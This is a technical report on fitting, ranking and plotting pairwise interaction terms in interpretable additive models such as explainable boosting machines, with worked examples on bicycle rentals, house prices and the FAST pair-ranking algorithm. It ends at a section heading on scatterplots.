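# Pairwise interaction terms in interpretable additive models: fitting, plotting and checking them against known facts

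## Additive models and what a pairwise term adds

An additive model predicts an outcome by adding up separate contributions, one from each input, or feature. In practice, features are the columns of a table, such as a patient's age and blood pressure or a house's size and location. Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani developed the general form in the 1980s under the name generalized additive model, or GAM. A person can inspect the whole model by plotting each contribution as a curve. A pairwise-interaction model, or GA2M, adds a limited number of terms that each depend on two features. The most widely used version, the explainable boosting machine (EBM) in Microsoft's InterpretML software library, builds each term from many small decision trees.

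Interest in these models comes largely from medicine, lending and the courts, where people want to see what a prediction is based on before they rely on it. They hope to check the plots against what they already know. For example, a model of Californian house prices should show high values around San Francisco and Los Angeles.

### The additive formula

Written out for p features, the additive model is

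g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

Here E[y] is the expected outcome for a case with these feature values, β₀ is a constant, and each f is a function of one feature only. The link function g sets the scale on which the contributions add. For a price, g is usually the identity, so the contributions add in dollars. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, g is usually the logit, log(p/(1 − p)). The sum on the right can then take any value, and the inverse of g converts it to a probability between 0 and 1. Models of counts, such as insurance claims, often use the logarithm. In an example from Koike (2026), in *BAM*, body mass index and blood pressure each yield a score for disease risk, and the total risk is the sum of these scores and the constant.

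Each f is a shape function. An older name for the shape function of a single feature is main effect. In a model of hourly bicycle rentals, for example, the shape function for the hour of the day gives the number of rentals each hour adds to or subtracts from the average, and the plot of those numbers is a curve over the day. In an EBM, the function is a lookup table. According to InterpretML's *Explainable Boosting Machine*, the software looks up one number per term, adds the numbers and converts the sum into a prediction.

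Bicycle rentals also show the limits of using a single curve for each feature. On working days, rentals peak during the morning and evening commutes, while on days off they rise to one broad peak around midday. In *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026), a model with a separate hour curve for each kind of day gives 8 am a contribution of +246 rentals on a working day and −122 on a day off. Moving from 8 am to 10 am lowers the model's prediction by 353 on a working day and raises it by 134 on a day off. A plain additive model can give 8 am only one contribution, which is an average of the two. Adding a main effect for working days does not fix this, because it shifts the curve by the same amount at every hour.

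A pairwise-interaction model repairs it with a second sum:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Each fᵢⱼ is the shape function of a pair of features. Its plot, called the interaction surface, is usually a heatmap with one feature along each side and colour showing the value. The second sum seldom covers every pair, because p features form p(p − 1)/2 pairs, which is 28 for eight features and 1,225 for fifty. The fitting algorithm normally ranks the pairs and keeps the most promising.

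### Interaction as a failure of additivity

Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of interaction*, define a statistical interaction as a particular kind of nonadditivity. They regret the term because a statistical interaction does not imply that, say, two substances act on each other in the body. Tsang, Enouen and Liu (2021), in *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction*, give the usual formal definition. Features i and j interact in a function F if F cannot be written as the sum of two functions, one that ignores xᵢ and one that ignores xⱼ. This gives a practical test, since the two features interact if the change in F from a fixed step in xᵢ ever depends on xⱼ.

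Lou, Caruana and colleagues, in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, the 2013 paper that introduced GA2Ms, illustrate the definition with a function of three positive features:

F = log(x₁² x₃) + x₂x₃

The formula multiplies x₁² by x₃, which suggests that x₁ and x₃ interact. But the logarithm of a product is a sum, so

F = 2 log x₁ + log x₃ + x₂x₃

Raising x₁ from 1 to 2 increases F by 2 log 2, about 1.39, whatever the values of x₂ and x₃, so x₁ interacts with neither. Raising x₂ from 1 to 2 increases F by x₃, so the effect of x₂ depends on x₃, and (x₂, x₃) is the only interacting pair. Main effects plus a pairwise term for (x₂, x₃) can reproduce F exactly, which main effects alone cannot do, however flexible their curves.

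### The scale of the outcome

As in that example, taking the logarithm of the outcome can remove an interaction, even one that looks beyond dispute. If y = x₁x₂, a step in x₁ changes y by an amount proportional to x₂, so the features interact. But log y = log x₁ + log x₂ is additive, and only the scale of the outcome has changed. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, using outcomes that blend the two cases, (1 − λ) log(x₁x₂) + λx₁x₂. At λ = 0, their procedure found two logarithmic main effects and no interaction. As λ grew, the main effects became straighter and an interaction grew stronger while keeping the same pattern.

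This also holds when the data are noisy. A simulation in *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) draws 1,000 observations in which log y is the sum of two features and random error. In a regression for log y, the product of the features has a coefficient of −0.018, which is not significantly different from zero (p = 0.57), but in a regression for y the product term is statistically significant.

Berrington de González and Cox discuss a study of lung cancer in which smokers had 21.7 times the risk of people with neither exposure, people with substantial asbestos exposure had 10.2 times the risk, and people with both had 43.1 times. If the excess risks added, the figure for both would be 21.7 + 10.2 − 1 = 30.9. If the risks multiplied, it would be about 221. The observed 43.1 is significantly below the product but not significantly above the sum. The data are therefore consistent with no interaction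 on the risk scale but show a strong negative interaction on the logarithmic scale. Berrington de González and Cox add that biological knowledge rarely favours one scale over the other, so the choice has to depend on the purpose of the analysis.

The absence of a pair term in a classifier means only that the features add on the scale of the link. They can still interact on the probability scale. For example, if a model with a logit link has a constant of −3 and two risk factors that each add 1.5, the predicted probability is about 5% with neither factor, 18% with one and 50% with both. The second factor adds about 13 percentage points by itself and 32 when the first is already present. The model's plots include no surface that displays this interaction.

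When an effect changes sign between groups, no change of scale that keeps outcomes in the same order can remove the interaction. Berrington de González and Cox cite a British cohort in which one type of hormone-replacement therapy was associated with a higher risk of endometrial cancer among women of normal weight (1.54 times the risk of women who had never used it) and a lower risk among obese women (0.67 times). The effect of moving from 8 am to 10 am in the bicycle data also changes sign.

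### Joint effect and interaction surface

Two different pictures can be used to show what a pair of features does, and they are easy to confuse. The textbook chapter *Feature Interaction* gives an example with four predicted house prices. In a good location, a big house costs 400,000 and a small one 200,000; in a bad location, they cost 250,000 and 150,000. Size and location interact because a big house costs 200,000 more than a small one in the good location but only 100,000 more in the bad one.

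The constant is the average of the four prices, 250,000. The main effect of location is the average price in each location minus the constant, and the main effect of size is calculated the same way. The interaction surface is what remains in each cell after subtracting the constant and both main effects. Gao and Sun (2026), in *Beyond Interaction Scores*, use the same arithmetic on larger grids. They subtract the row and column averages from each cell's value, then add back the grand average because the two subtractions removed it twice. The parts of the house prices, in thousands, are as follows.

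| House | Constant | Location | Size | Interaction surface | Joint effect | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good location, big | 250 | +50 | +75 | +25 | +150 | 400 |
| Good location, small | 250 | +50 | −75 | −25 | −50 | 200 |
| Bad location, big | 250 | −50 | +75 | −25 | 0 | 250 |
| Bad location, small | 250 | −50 | −75 | +25 | −100 | 150 |

The joint effect is the sum of the two main effects and the interaction surface, and it ranks the houses in order of price. The interaction surface is +25 for both the most expensive house and the cheapest, so anyone who read it as a map of prices would badly misjudge the cheapest one. For that house, the small one in the bad location, +25 means that it costs 25,000 more than the 125,000 the main effects alone would predict.

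The risk is greatest when the two features are coordinates. Latitude alone means little to a house buyer, because a place is a combination of latitude and longitude. Berrington de González and Cox suggest that when features only locate a point in a space, it may be best to study the expected outcome as one function of both features instead of dividing it into main effects and an interaction. In this report's terms, that means looking at the joint effect. The division is also partly a matter of convention. The textbook chapter starts from the cheapest house and assigns a single bonus of 100,000 to the big house in the good location, but starting from a different house would change the terms without changing the predictions.

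### Why the models stop at two features

Lou and colleagues justified pairwise terms by noting that a function of two features can be drawn as a heatmap, so people can still inspect a model made only of curves and heatmaps. A function of three features can be drawn only in slices. Fifty features also give 19,600 candidate triples, compared with 1,225 pairs. Computation alone does not rule out higher-order terms, and according to InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor*, the EBM software accepts them if the user lists them by hand. *A Detailed Survey of Machine Learning Interpretability through Feature Interactions*, by Enouen and Liu, describes a spectrum along which adding higher orders of interaction eventually allows a model to represent any function but makes it steadily harder to interpret. A model that stops at pairs cannot represent some patterns exactly. For example, if the working-day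 rhythm of bicycle rentals changes from one year to the next, no sum of curves and pairwise surfaces can express that change exactly.

Because of this restriction, an EBM's plots show the same values the model uses to make predictions. The model adds the term values to a constant and applies the inverse link to the sum, so a reader could recompute any prediction from the plots to within the accuracy of the drawing. With a black box, such as a deep neural network, an analyst instead constructs an explanation after training the model. LIME, for example, fits a simple linear model around a single data point, and SHAP divides a prediction into one share per feature. Koike points out that such explanations can differ substantially from what the model actually does.

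The plots therefore represent the model accurately, but they can still misrepresent the world, because a model can fit noise or attribute one feature's influence to another feature correlated with it. The plots also do not establish causes. Enouen and Liu warn that causal claims need causal assumptions, which most interpretability work does not supply.

### The claim and the objections

Lou and colleagues postulated that for many problems GA2Ms can be "both intelligible and accurate". To support the claim of accuracy, they compared models on ten datasets, where GA2Ms came close to random forests, a strong black-box method. To support the claim of intelligibility, they argued that people can visualize terms of one or two dimensions, and they showed plots from a model that ranks web pages. They judged these plots intelligible to experts but did not test any readers. InterpretML's documentation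 makes the stronger claim that EBMs are "completely interpretable".

Several 2026 papers dispute this. Koike argues that the surfaces have such jagged contours and sharp local fluctuations that practitioners cannot check them against knowledge of the field. The evidence is mainly a set of EBM plots for the survival of Titanic passengers, whose legibility Koike judged. *Interpretability-by-Design* objects to the number of plots. In its bicycle model, the influence of the hour is spread over one curve and seven surfaces, and across 24 datasets the EBMs had about 14 or 15 surfaces each. Both papers propose a simpler rival, which gives them a reason to emphasize EBMs' weaknesses. The number of surfaces is not a matter of taste, but it depends on a setting. Koike reports a default of five pairs per feature, whereas the EBM regressor's documentation gives 0.9. With twenty features, these defaults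 would produce 100 and 18 surfaces respectively. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) also treats each added interaction as a burden on the reader and seeks to keep the list short.

Two papers that apply these models raise further doubts in passing, without testing them. *Can machine learning for quantum-gas experiments be explainable?* (2026) notes that when many functions are fitted together, different terms can account for the same variation, which makes each less stable. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) observes that an accurate and transparent model may still give explanations that expert knowledge does not justify.

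The dispute comes down to four questions, and they call for different kinds of evidence:

1. Is the surface well defined, or can the same predictions go with several different surfaces? Mathematics can settle this.
2. Is the surface correct? Simulations help here, because their designers know which interactions they put in.
3. Can people read it? Only experiments with readers can show whether they draw the right conclusions from a heatmap.
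4. Does it agree with known facts? That requires cases in which somebody knows the answer independently of the model, as with the places in California where houses are expensive.

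## How pairwise models are fitted and how pairs are chosen

A dataset usually has far more pairs of features than anyone wants to plot, so a pairwise-interaction model needs a way to choose among them. Lou and colleagues began from a procedure that would choose by brute force. It fits the best additive model and computes the residuals, the parts of the outcomes that the model leaves unexplained. It then fits a trial surface to the residuals for every pair, adds the pair that removes the most error, refits the whole model and starts again. On large datasets this is too slow, so their practical method goes through the steps only once:

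1. Fit the main effects by boosting until they stop improving.
2. Freeze them and compute the residuals.
3. Rank every pair on the residuals with FAST, a test much cheaper than fitting a surface.
4. Fit surfaces to the residuals for the K highest-ranked pairs.

Lou and colleagues chose K, the number of pairs in the model, according to the available computing power. In their accuracy experiments, K was 1,000 on five of the ten datasets. Nobody could inspect that many surfaces, so those five results are weak evidence of how accurate a model with few enough pairs to inspect would be.

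### Boosting and the frozen main effects

Boosting adds small trees one at a time, and each corrects part of the remaining error. *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (2025) describes the EBM version, which starts from the constant that minimizes the error. The algorithm then takes one feature, finds the cut that best separates high residuals from low ones, and computes the average residual on each side. It adds only a small fraction of those averages to the model, recomputes the residuals and moves to the next feature. Suppose houses in districts above some income level sell for 50,000 dollars more than the model so far predicts. With a learning rate of 0.04, the next tree raises their predictions by 2,000 dollars. The trees on one feature add up to a step function of that feature, so the model stays additive however many trees it contains.

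When the main-effect curves are frozen before the interactions are fitted, they absorb whatever part of an interaction they can explain. Hu, Nair and colleagues (2023) illustrate this in *Interpretable Machine Learning based on Functional ANOVA Framework* with the function x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂. If the two features are highly correlated, the product x₁x₂ behaves much like the square of either one. The main effects fitted in the first stage therefore become partly quadratic, and the surface fitted afterwards shows a weaker interaction than the function contains.

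Researchers disagree on whether freezing the main effects also makes the surfaces pure, meaning free of anything a main effect could express. Van Ness, Block and Udell (2024) freeze the main effects in *DNAMite*, a neural model for predicting survival times, so that they can skip purification. Hu and colleagues purify anyway, because surfaces fitted to residuals may still overlap with the main effects. A surface is pure if the residuals average zero at every value of each feature and the surface reproduces the mean residual in every cell. In practice, algorithms stop early, smooth their surfaces and fit several at once, so they meet these conditions only roughly, which supports purifying anyway.

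### FAST step by step

FAST scores a pair of features by fitting a simple surface and measuring how much squared error it removes. It first sorts each feature into b bins with equal numbers of observations. It then places one cut on each feature, which divides the plane into four quadrants, and predicts the mean residual in each. It tries every combination of cuts and keeps the one that removes the most squared error.

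If quadrant r contains nᵣ observations whose residuals sum to Sᵣ, predicting their mean instead of zero removes Sᵣ²/nᵣ of squared error. The score of a pair is therefore

score = the largest value, over all pairs of cuts, of Σᵣ Sᵣ²/nᵣ

This needs only a sum and a count for each quadrant. A naive program would read through the whole dataset again for every combination of cuts. FAST reads it once per pair and fills two b × b grids, one with the sum of residuals in each cell and one with the number of observations. It then turns the grids into cumulative histograms, or running totals. Call the total residual T, the total to the left of the first cut L, the total below the second cut B, and the total that is both left and below A. The four quadrant sums follow by subtraction:

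- lower left: A
- upper left: L − A
- lower right: B − A
- upper right: T − L − B + A

For example, with T = 0, L = 30, B = 10 and A = 25, the sums are 25, 5, −15 and −15. When the first cut moves one bin to the right, A changes by the sum of the cells in the new column that lie below the second cut, so another running total gives A. Each combination of cuts then takes the same few operations, however many rows the dataset has. Each pair takes O(b² + N) time, where N is the number of observations, because it requires one pass over the data and one over the grid.

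Lou and colleagues used eight bins for FAST in their experiments. *measure_interactions*, the function that runs FAST in Microsoft's InterpretML software, defaults to 32. Eight bins allow 7 × 7 = 49 combinations of cuts, so with 10,000 observations, rescanning the data for each combination would mean reading 490,000 rows per pair instead of 10,000. On a ten-feature problem of that size, FAST ranked all 45 pairs in less than a second after the main effects were fitted.

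### Why an ordinary tree can miss an interaction

Take 400 observations, 100 in each quadrant and evenly spread within it, with these mean residuals:

| | x₁ low | x₁ high |
|---|---|---|
| x₂ high | −1 | +1 |
| x₂ low | +1 | −1 |

Any single vertical or horizontal cut leaves equal numbers of positive and negative residuals on each side. Both sides average zero, so the cut doesn't reduce the squared error. With both cuts in the middle, the residuals in each quadrant sum to +100 or −100 over 100 observations, so each quadrant reduces the squared error by 100²/100 = 100. The quadrant model therefore reduces it by 400 in total.

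An ordinary decision tree is greedy. It makes the first cut that reduces the error most by itself, then treats each side in the same way. Here no first cut reduces the error, so the tree either stops, if it requires some gain before splitting, or picks a cut arbitrarily. If it cuts x₁ a quarter of the way along instead of in the middle, the best second cuts recover only about 133 of the 400.

Lou and colleagues point out that a greedy tree's first cut is always effectively random in their second stage, because boosting has already run until no cut on a single feature helps. They therefore fit surfaces with a less greedy tree. It tries every cut on one feature, and for each it finds the best cut on the other feature separately on either side, which gives three cuts and four leaves. It then swaps the features and keeps the better result. The totals computed for FAST make this search quick as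 well. They also tried to detect interactions by counting how often two features appeared together on the branches of ordinary trees, but the counts matched the true interactions poorly, even after they added one step of lookahead when growing the trees.

*Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) describes FAST as effective when the interacting features also carry a moderate signal of their own. That signal is not always necessary, because in the example FAST accounts for the entire pattern even though neither feature has any signal of its own.

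FAST has three other weaknesses. One cut per feature is too coarse for patterns that reverse several times. If the same 400 residuals alternate on a four-by-four checkerboard, the best quadrant model removes only about 44 of the 400 units of squared error. A main effect that the first stage hasn't fully fitted can also look like an interaction. If that stage leaves a step of ±0.5 halfway along one feature, every pair that includes the feature scores at least 100 on 400 observations. FAST also scores each pair separately, so when x₃ is nearly a copy of x₂, the pair (x₁, x₃) scores almost as high as the true pair (x₁, x₂). Lou and colleagues accept some false pairs and expect the surface-fitting stage to shrink them.

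### The explainable boosting machine today

The EBM keeps the two stages, but its details have changed since 2013. The defaults below come from InterpretML's *Hyperparameters*. In mid-2026, the newest InterpretML release on the package index piwheels was 0.7.8, from March 2026.

| Setting | Regression | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs per feature | 5 | 3 |
| Learning rate | 0.04 | 0.015 |
| Smoothing rounds for main effects | 500 | 75 |
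| Smoothing rounds for surfaces | 100 | 75 |
| Models averaged | 14 | 14 |
| Data held out from each model | 15% | 15% |
| Maximum bins per feature, main effects | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Maximum bins per feature, surfaces | 64 | 64 |

The 0.9 pairs per feature mentioned earlier was the default in older releases. Version 0.6.12 raised the number in June 2025, according to the release notes in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of interpret*. At the default of five pairs per feature, a regression with eleven features or fewer includes every possible pair, so FAST excludes nothing. The Californian housing data have eight features and 28 possible pairs, fewer than the default of 40. The software's tutorial on those data, InterpretML's *Interpretable Regression*, sets the number of pairs to three instead.

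According to InterpretML, regression models with 25 to 50 pairs per feature tend to predict best, but that is usually too many pairs to interpret. It recommends fitting more pairs than one wants and then dropping the least important.

Each of the 14 models, or bags, holds out a different random 15% of the data and stops training when its predictions for that part no longer improve. The EBM averages their curves and surfaces and uses the spread among them to draw error bars. Because each bag trains on 85% of the same dataset, the spread understates how much the plots would change with fresh data. For a simple average, the standard deviation across such bags would be about 42% of the true standard error. *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (2026) modifies the boosting procedure to give such uncertainty estimates a stronger theoretical basis.

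The order in which the algorithm fits the features has also changed. InterpretML's overview describes cyclic boosting, which trains on one feature at a time, in rotation, with a very low learning rate. This prevents the first of several correlated features from being assigned all of their shared effect. Since version 0.5.1, released in February 2024, the default has also included greedy steps, which update the term with the largest estimated gain. There are now ten greedy steps for each cyclic one. Because "cyclic progress" is set to zero by default, the cyclic passes mainly update the estimates of each term's gain, while the greedy steps do the fitting. Version 0.5.1 also introduced smoothing, in which heavily restrained early rounds establish the basic shape of each curve. InterpretML warns that greedy steps and smoothing may both alter the learned graphs, so analysts who fit the same data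 with releases from 2023 and 2026 may see different plots.

A surface can have up to 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells. A typical 80% training sample of the Californian data has 16,512 observations, an average of about four per cell on a grid that size. House locations are not spread evenly, so some cells have fewer.

Users can also run the stages by hand. InterpretML's tutorial *Custom Interactions* fits a model with main effects only, runs FAST on what that model leaves unexplained, fits a second model containing only the ten best pairs, and merges the two models. This lets an analyst add a pair that domain knowledge suggests or remove one that makes no sense. The same procedure works for triples, but the software does not plot them.

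### How important is a term?

After fitting, the software ranks the terms so that readers know where to look first. Lou and colleagues ranked terms by the standard deviation of their values across the data. According to InterpretML's *Group Importances*, the EBM uses a term's average absolute contribution over the training data or, alternatively, its range, which is its highest value minus its lowest.

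These measures can rank interactions very differently, because an interaction often has a large effect on a few cases and none on the rest. Suppose a surface adds 10 for one patient in a hundred and nothing for the others. After centring, its average absolute contribution is about 0.2, its standard deviation about 1 and its range 10. InterpretML's example model of diabetes progression has nine pairs. The surface for body mass index and blood pressure ranks sixth by average contribution and first by range, while the surface for body mass index and a blood measurement labelled s4 ranks second by average and last by range. Dropping the least important pairs therefore requires deciding whether a rare, large effect counts as important.

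### Spline surfaces

Statisticians fitted additive models with splines long before anyone fitted them with boosted trees. As *When are novel methods for analyzing complex chemical mixtures in epidemiology beneficial?* (2025) explains, a spline curve is a weighted sum of k fixed, smooth bumps, and a penalty on the weights discourages wiggles. A tensor-product surface multiplies every bump in one feature by every bump in the other:

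f(x, z) = Σᵣ Σₛ βᵣₛ Bᵣ(x) Bₛ(z)

With ten bumps per feature, a curve has ten coefficients, a surface has 100 and a three-feature term has 1,000. The fitted surface is smooth, without the steps of an EBM, which makes it more pleasant to look at. But it also extends smoothly across regions with no data, where the plot may show no sign of a problem.

The analyst usually names the pairs in advance or tests them one by one. The R package mgcv provides significance tests for smooth terms. According to the epidemiology paper, these tests may perform poorly when the features are correlated, and interactions are often impractical unless there are few features. Lou and colleagues also considered testing every pair impractical, because it requires fitting the full model with all of them. *Predicting Census Survey Response Rates With Parsimonious Additive Models and Structured Interactions* (2021) automates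 the choice by fitting smooth curves and surfaces while keeping the number of terms small. An extension restricts which surfaces may accompany which curves.

### Hierarchy rules

A hierarchy rule, also known as heredity, limits which pairs may enter the model according to which features have main effects. Strong heredity, as *LIT-LVM* (2025) defines it, requires both features in a pair to have main effects, while weak heredity requires only one. If five of twenty features have main effects, weak heredity allows 85 of the 190 possible pairs and strong heredity allows ten.

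*GAMI-Net* (2020) builds the weak rule into a neural network. Each main effect is a small network with one input, and each surface is a small network with two. According to Hu and colleagues, the algorithm fits the main effects, removes those that do not help on held-out data, and considers only pairs that include at least one remaining main effect. It ranks these pairs with FAST, fits the best ones, and again removes those that do not help. It then retrains all the remaining terms together, including the main effects. A penalty called marginal clarity discourages a surface from resembling its own main effects. With a standard choice of network unit, the surfaces consist of flat, tilted facets whose edges can run at any angle, whereas the steps of an EBM run parallel to the axes.

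The *GAMI-Net* paper justifies heredity partly because it reduces the search and partly because a meta-analysis of published factorial experiments found that interactions tended to follow the rule. However, researchers choose the factors in such experiments because they expect them to matter, while an observational dataset may include columns that no one expected to matter.

The 400-observation example breaks the rule completely because neither feature has a main effect, but this depends on the data being perfectly balanced. If 300 of the observations had high x₂ and 100 had low x₂, the average residual would be −0.5 for low x₁ and +0.5 for high x₁. Feature x₁ would then have a main effect but x₂ would not, so weak heredity would allow the pair and strong heredity would exclude it.

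*Sparse Deep Additive Model with Interactions* (2025) uses this observation to look first for features whose individual effects show traces of an interaction, then search for pairs only among them. It does not impose a heredity rule on the final model. The paper proves that the traces vanish only under special symmetries, which it describes as rare in practice. However, even an approximate symmetry can make the trace too faint to detect in a small sample.

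*Univariate-Guided Interaction Modeling* (2025) tests each pair by regressing the outcome on the two features and their product. It ranks the pairs by how much the product contributes and keeps those above a large gap in the ranking. It can keep none if no pair stands out. Every interaction is modeled as a product, so the slope in one feature changes linearly with the other. This makes the method easy to describe and means it needs little data, but it can miss strong interactions of other shapes. For example, if the outcome depends on |x₁|x₂ and x₁ is spread symmetrically around zero, the product x₁x₂ contributes nothing on average, so the test doesn't detect the interaction.

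### Choosing pairs during training

FAST, heredity rules and product tests all choose pairs before fitting their surfaces. A neural model can instead learn the choice and the surfaces together. It can do this by giving each candidate pair a weight that training adjusts gradually, and pushing most of the weights to zero. Because the candidates are fitted in one model, a pair that duplicates another improves the fit less.

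NODE-GA2M, the pairwise version of NODE-GAM, does this with neural oblivious decision trees, whose splits are smooth enough for gradient-based training. Radenovic, Dubey and Mahajan (2022), in *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability*, say it selects features by back-propagation, the standard method for computing how each weight in a network should change. GRAND-SLAMIN also uses differentiable, tree-based shape functions. According to Koike, it structurally constrains which pairs may enter and learns a sparse selection of them. Both models can fit smoother surfaces than a sum of trees with hard splits. The drawback is that analysts have no separate ranking of pairs to examine, and a pair's absence may reflect the course of training as much as the data.

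Radenovic and colleagues fit every pair instead of choosing among them. For a dataset with 136 features, that means 9,180 surfaces. Giving each surface its own network, of the size others use for a single feature, would take nearly 59 million weights. Their model instead learns one set of basis surfaces that all pairs share, and each pair has only its own coefficients for mixing them. *Tree-like Pairwise Interaction Networks* (2025) also uses a single network for all pairs, with a short learned code to identify each one. Sharing makes it practical to fit every pair, but the reader still has thousands of heatmaps to look through. To address this, *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* (2026) reintroduces feature selection into models of this kind.

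### Trees with linear leaves

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2022) describe GAMI-Tree in *Using Model-Based Trees with Boosting to Fit Low-Order Functional ANOVA Models*. Their 2023 paper calls the approach GAMI-Lin-T. Like an EBM, GAMI-Tree uses boosted trees. An EBM tree predicts a constant in each leaf, whereas a GAMI-Tree tree for a pair splits on one feature and fits a line or a simple spline in the other. The resulting surface consists of strips, and along each strip the value changes in straight segments instead of jumps.

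This also removes the difficulty with the first cut. In the 400-observation example, suppose the tree cuts x₁ in the middle and fits a straight line in x₂ on each side. The lines slope in opposite directions and together reduce the squared error from 400 to 100. The first cut now shows a large gain because the algorithm evaluates it together with the lines in x₂.

GAMI-Tree ranks pairs with the same kind of tree instead of FAST's quadrants. For each pair, it fits two trees to the residuals, swapping the features' roles in the second, and uses the smaller error as the score. By default it selects ten pairs, fits them, returns to the main effects and repeats the cycle for up to five rounds. A pair left out of one round can therefore enter in the next, and the main effects can change after the surfaces are fitted. Purification comes at the end. Even with the repeated rounds, Hu and colleagues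 report fitting times from under a minute to a few minutes for 50 features and between 100,000 and 10 million observations.

### The H-statistic and other detectors

An analyst can also look for interactions inside a black-box model that has already been fitted. The best-known measure for this is the H-statistic of Jerome Friedman and Bogdan Popescu. It relies on partial dependence: set a feature to a chosen value in every row of the data, leave the other features as they are, and average the model's predictions. Doing this for one feature gives a curve Fᵢ, and doing it for two gives a surface Fᵢⱼ. After centring all of them at zero, the statistic is

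H²ᵢⱼ = Σₖ [Fᵢⱼ(xₖᵢ, xₖⱼ) − Fᵢ(xₖᵢ) − Fⱼ(xₖⱼ)]² / Σₖ Fᵢⱼ(xₖᵢ, xₖⱼ)²

where k runs over the observations. The documentation of the R package hstats explains it as the proportion of a pair's joint-effect variability that comes from the interaction. In the earlier example of four house prices, the joint effects were +150, −50, 0 and −100, and the interaction surface was +25 or −25 in every cell. If the four kinds of house are equally common, H² is 2,500/35,000, or about 0.07.

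Because H² is a proportion, it can rank pairs with very small interactions highest. A pair whose only effect is an interaction of ±1 has an H² of 1, although its interaction is 25 times smaller than the one between size and location. FAST measures the error removed, so it would rank the size and location pair higher.

A more serious weakness is that H can report spurious interactions where data are sparse, as Lou and colleagues warn. To compute the curve for latitude in California, for example, partial dependence combines the latitude of San Diego with the longitude of every house in the data, including those on the far northern coast. Many of these combinations lie in the Pacific Ocean, where the data contain no houses, so the model's predictions there are arbitrary but still enter the average. H can also exceed 1, which the textbook chapter *Feature Interaction* calls more difficult to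 interpret.

Other detectors avoid the imaginary houses but have other drawbacks. GUIDE, which Lou and colleagues review, splits the plane of two features at their medians and counts the positive and negative residuals in each quadrant. Counting makes it robust to outliers but ignores the size of the residuals. Grove fits one model that is allowed to use an interaction and one that isn't, then compares their errors. Lou and colleagues thought it was probably the most accurate detector at the time, but one run on their ten-feature problem took almost a week.

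Two papers from 2026 propose other ways to detect interactions. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* scores pairs on a grid by how much information the two features together give about the outcome beyond what they give separately. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* takes its candidates from a foundation model, a large network trained in advance on many tables. Its method, TabDistill, can propose terms with three or more features, which FAST as published in 2013 cannot.

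## How an interaction surface is drawn

A fitted interaction surface is a grid of numbers that analysts can draw in several ways. The Bike Sharing dataset of bicycle rentals is a good test case because most people know when commuters travel. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* reports an EBM for this dataset with eleven features and ten surfaces. Seven of the surfaces include the hour of the day, so the hour appears in eight terms, counting its main effect.

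A numerical example helps show how each picture treats the pair of hour and working day. The same paper's simpler model has separate hour curves for working days and days off. Its values at 8 am are +246 rentals on working days and −122 on days off, and at 10 am they are −107 and +12. If we treat these values as the joint effect of the two features, and assume that two days in three are working days and that both kinds of day have the same average over 24 hours, then the working day has no main effect and the joint effect splits as follows.

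| | 8 am, working day | 8 am, day off | 10 am, working day | 10 am, day off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main effect of the hour | +123 | +123 | −67 | −67 |
| Interaction surface | +123 | −245 | −40 | +79 |
| Joint effect | +246 | −122 | −107 | +12 |

### Heatmaps

A heatmap of this pair has 24 columns and two rows, and the colour of each cell shows its value. Radenovic and colleagues describe heatmaps as the common choice for pairs, but concede that functions of two features are harder to visualize than curves.

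A heatmap's colours show a reader at once that 8 am on a day off is unusual, but make it hard to read off −245 or to judge that it is twice as far from zero as +123. A heatmap also colours every cell, even those with no observations.

### Contour plots and three-dimensional surfaces

A contour plot joins points of equal value with lines, as a hiking map does for altitude. Crowded lines mark a steep change, and closed rings mark a peak or a hollow. This suits two continuous features, such as temperature and humidity. It makes no sense when one feature is yes-or-no, such as whether a day is a working day, because the lines would pass through values between yes and no that no day can have.

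Koike draws a contour plot for Titanic passengers, from a model whose surfaces are each a single smooth hill or valley. One hill peaks at women in first class. The axes are sex, coded 0 or 1, and class, coded 1 to 3, so only six points in the plot correspond to possible passengers. Between those points, the contours show only the values of the model's formula. Contours also suit smooth surfaces better than the stepped surfaces of an EBM, where several lines bunch together along the edge of a cell.

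A three-dimensional plot shows the value as height. It conveys the general shape quickly, but high parts hide what is behind them, and perspective makes heights difficult to compare. In a plot of hour by temperature, the evening commute forms a ridge that can hide the early afternoon or the night, depending on the viewpoint. Rotating the plot on a screen solves this, but a printed plot shows only one angle. If the second feature is whether it is a working day, there are only two rows of heights, which are better shown as two curves on a flat plot.

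### One curve for each value of the other feature

Because the working-day variable has only two values, two curves over the 24 hours show all 48 numbers, and a reader can read the values off the vertical axis. Parallel curves would mean no interaction, since the gap between them would be the same at every hour. The working-day curve is 368 rentals above the day-off curve at 8 am and 119 below it at 10 am, so the curves cross in between.

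Tsang and colleagues give the algebra for the simplest interaction, a product of two features:

f(x, z) = w₁x + w₂z + w₃xz + b = (w₁ + w₃z)x + (w₂z + b)

For any fixed z, a linear model with the interaction term w₃xz is a straight line in x with slope w₁ + w₃z. A 1991 textbook by Aiken and West recommends drawing this line at a few representative values of z. If z is continuous, the analyst has to choose those values, and the plot doesn't show what happens between them. Suppose midday rentals rise with temperature up to 15°C and fall above that. Curves of rentals by hour drawn at 5°C and 25°C might then coincide, even though hour and temperature interact strongly.

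Sliced curves can also leave out a third feature. In the paper's simpler model, the effects of temperature and year change between 6 and 7 am. Moving a record from 6 to 7 am therefore changes the prediction by the difference between those two hours on the hour curve, plus another 36 to 334 rentals, depending on the record. The paper marks this point with a dotted line and an upward arrow, which shows the direction of the extra jump but not its size.

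### Scatterplots of the observations

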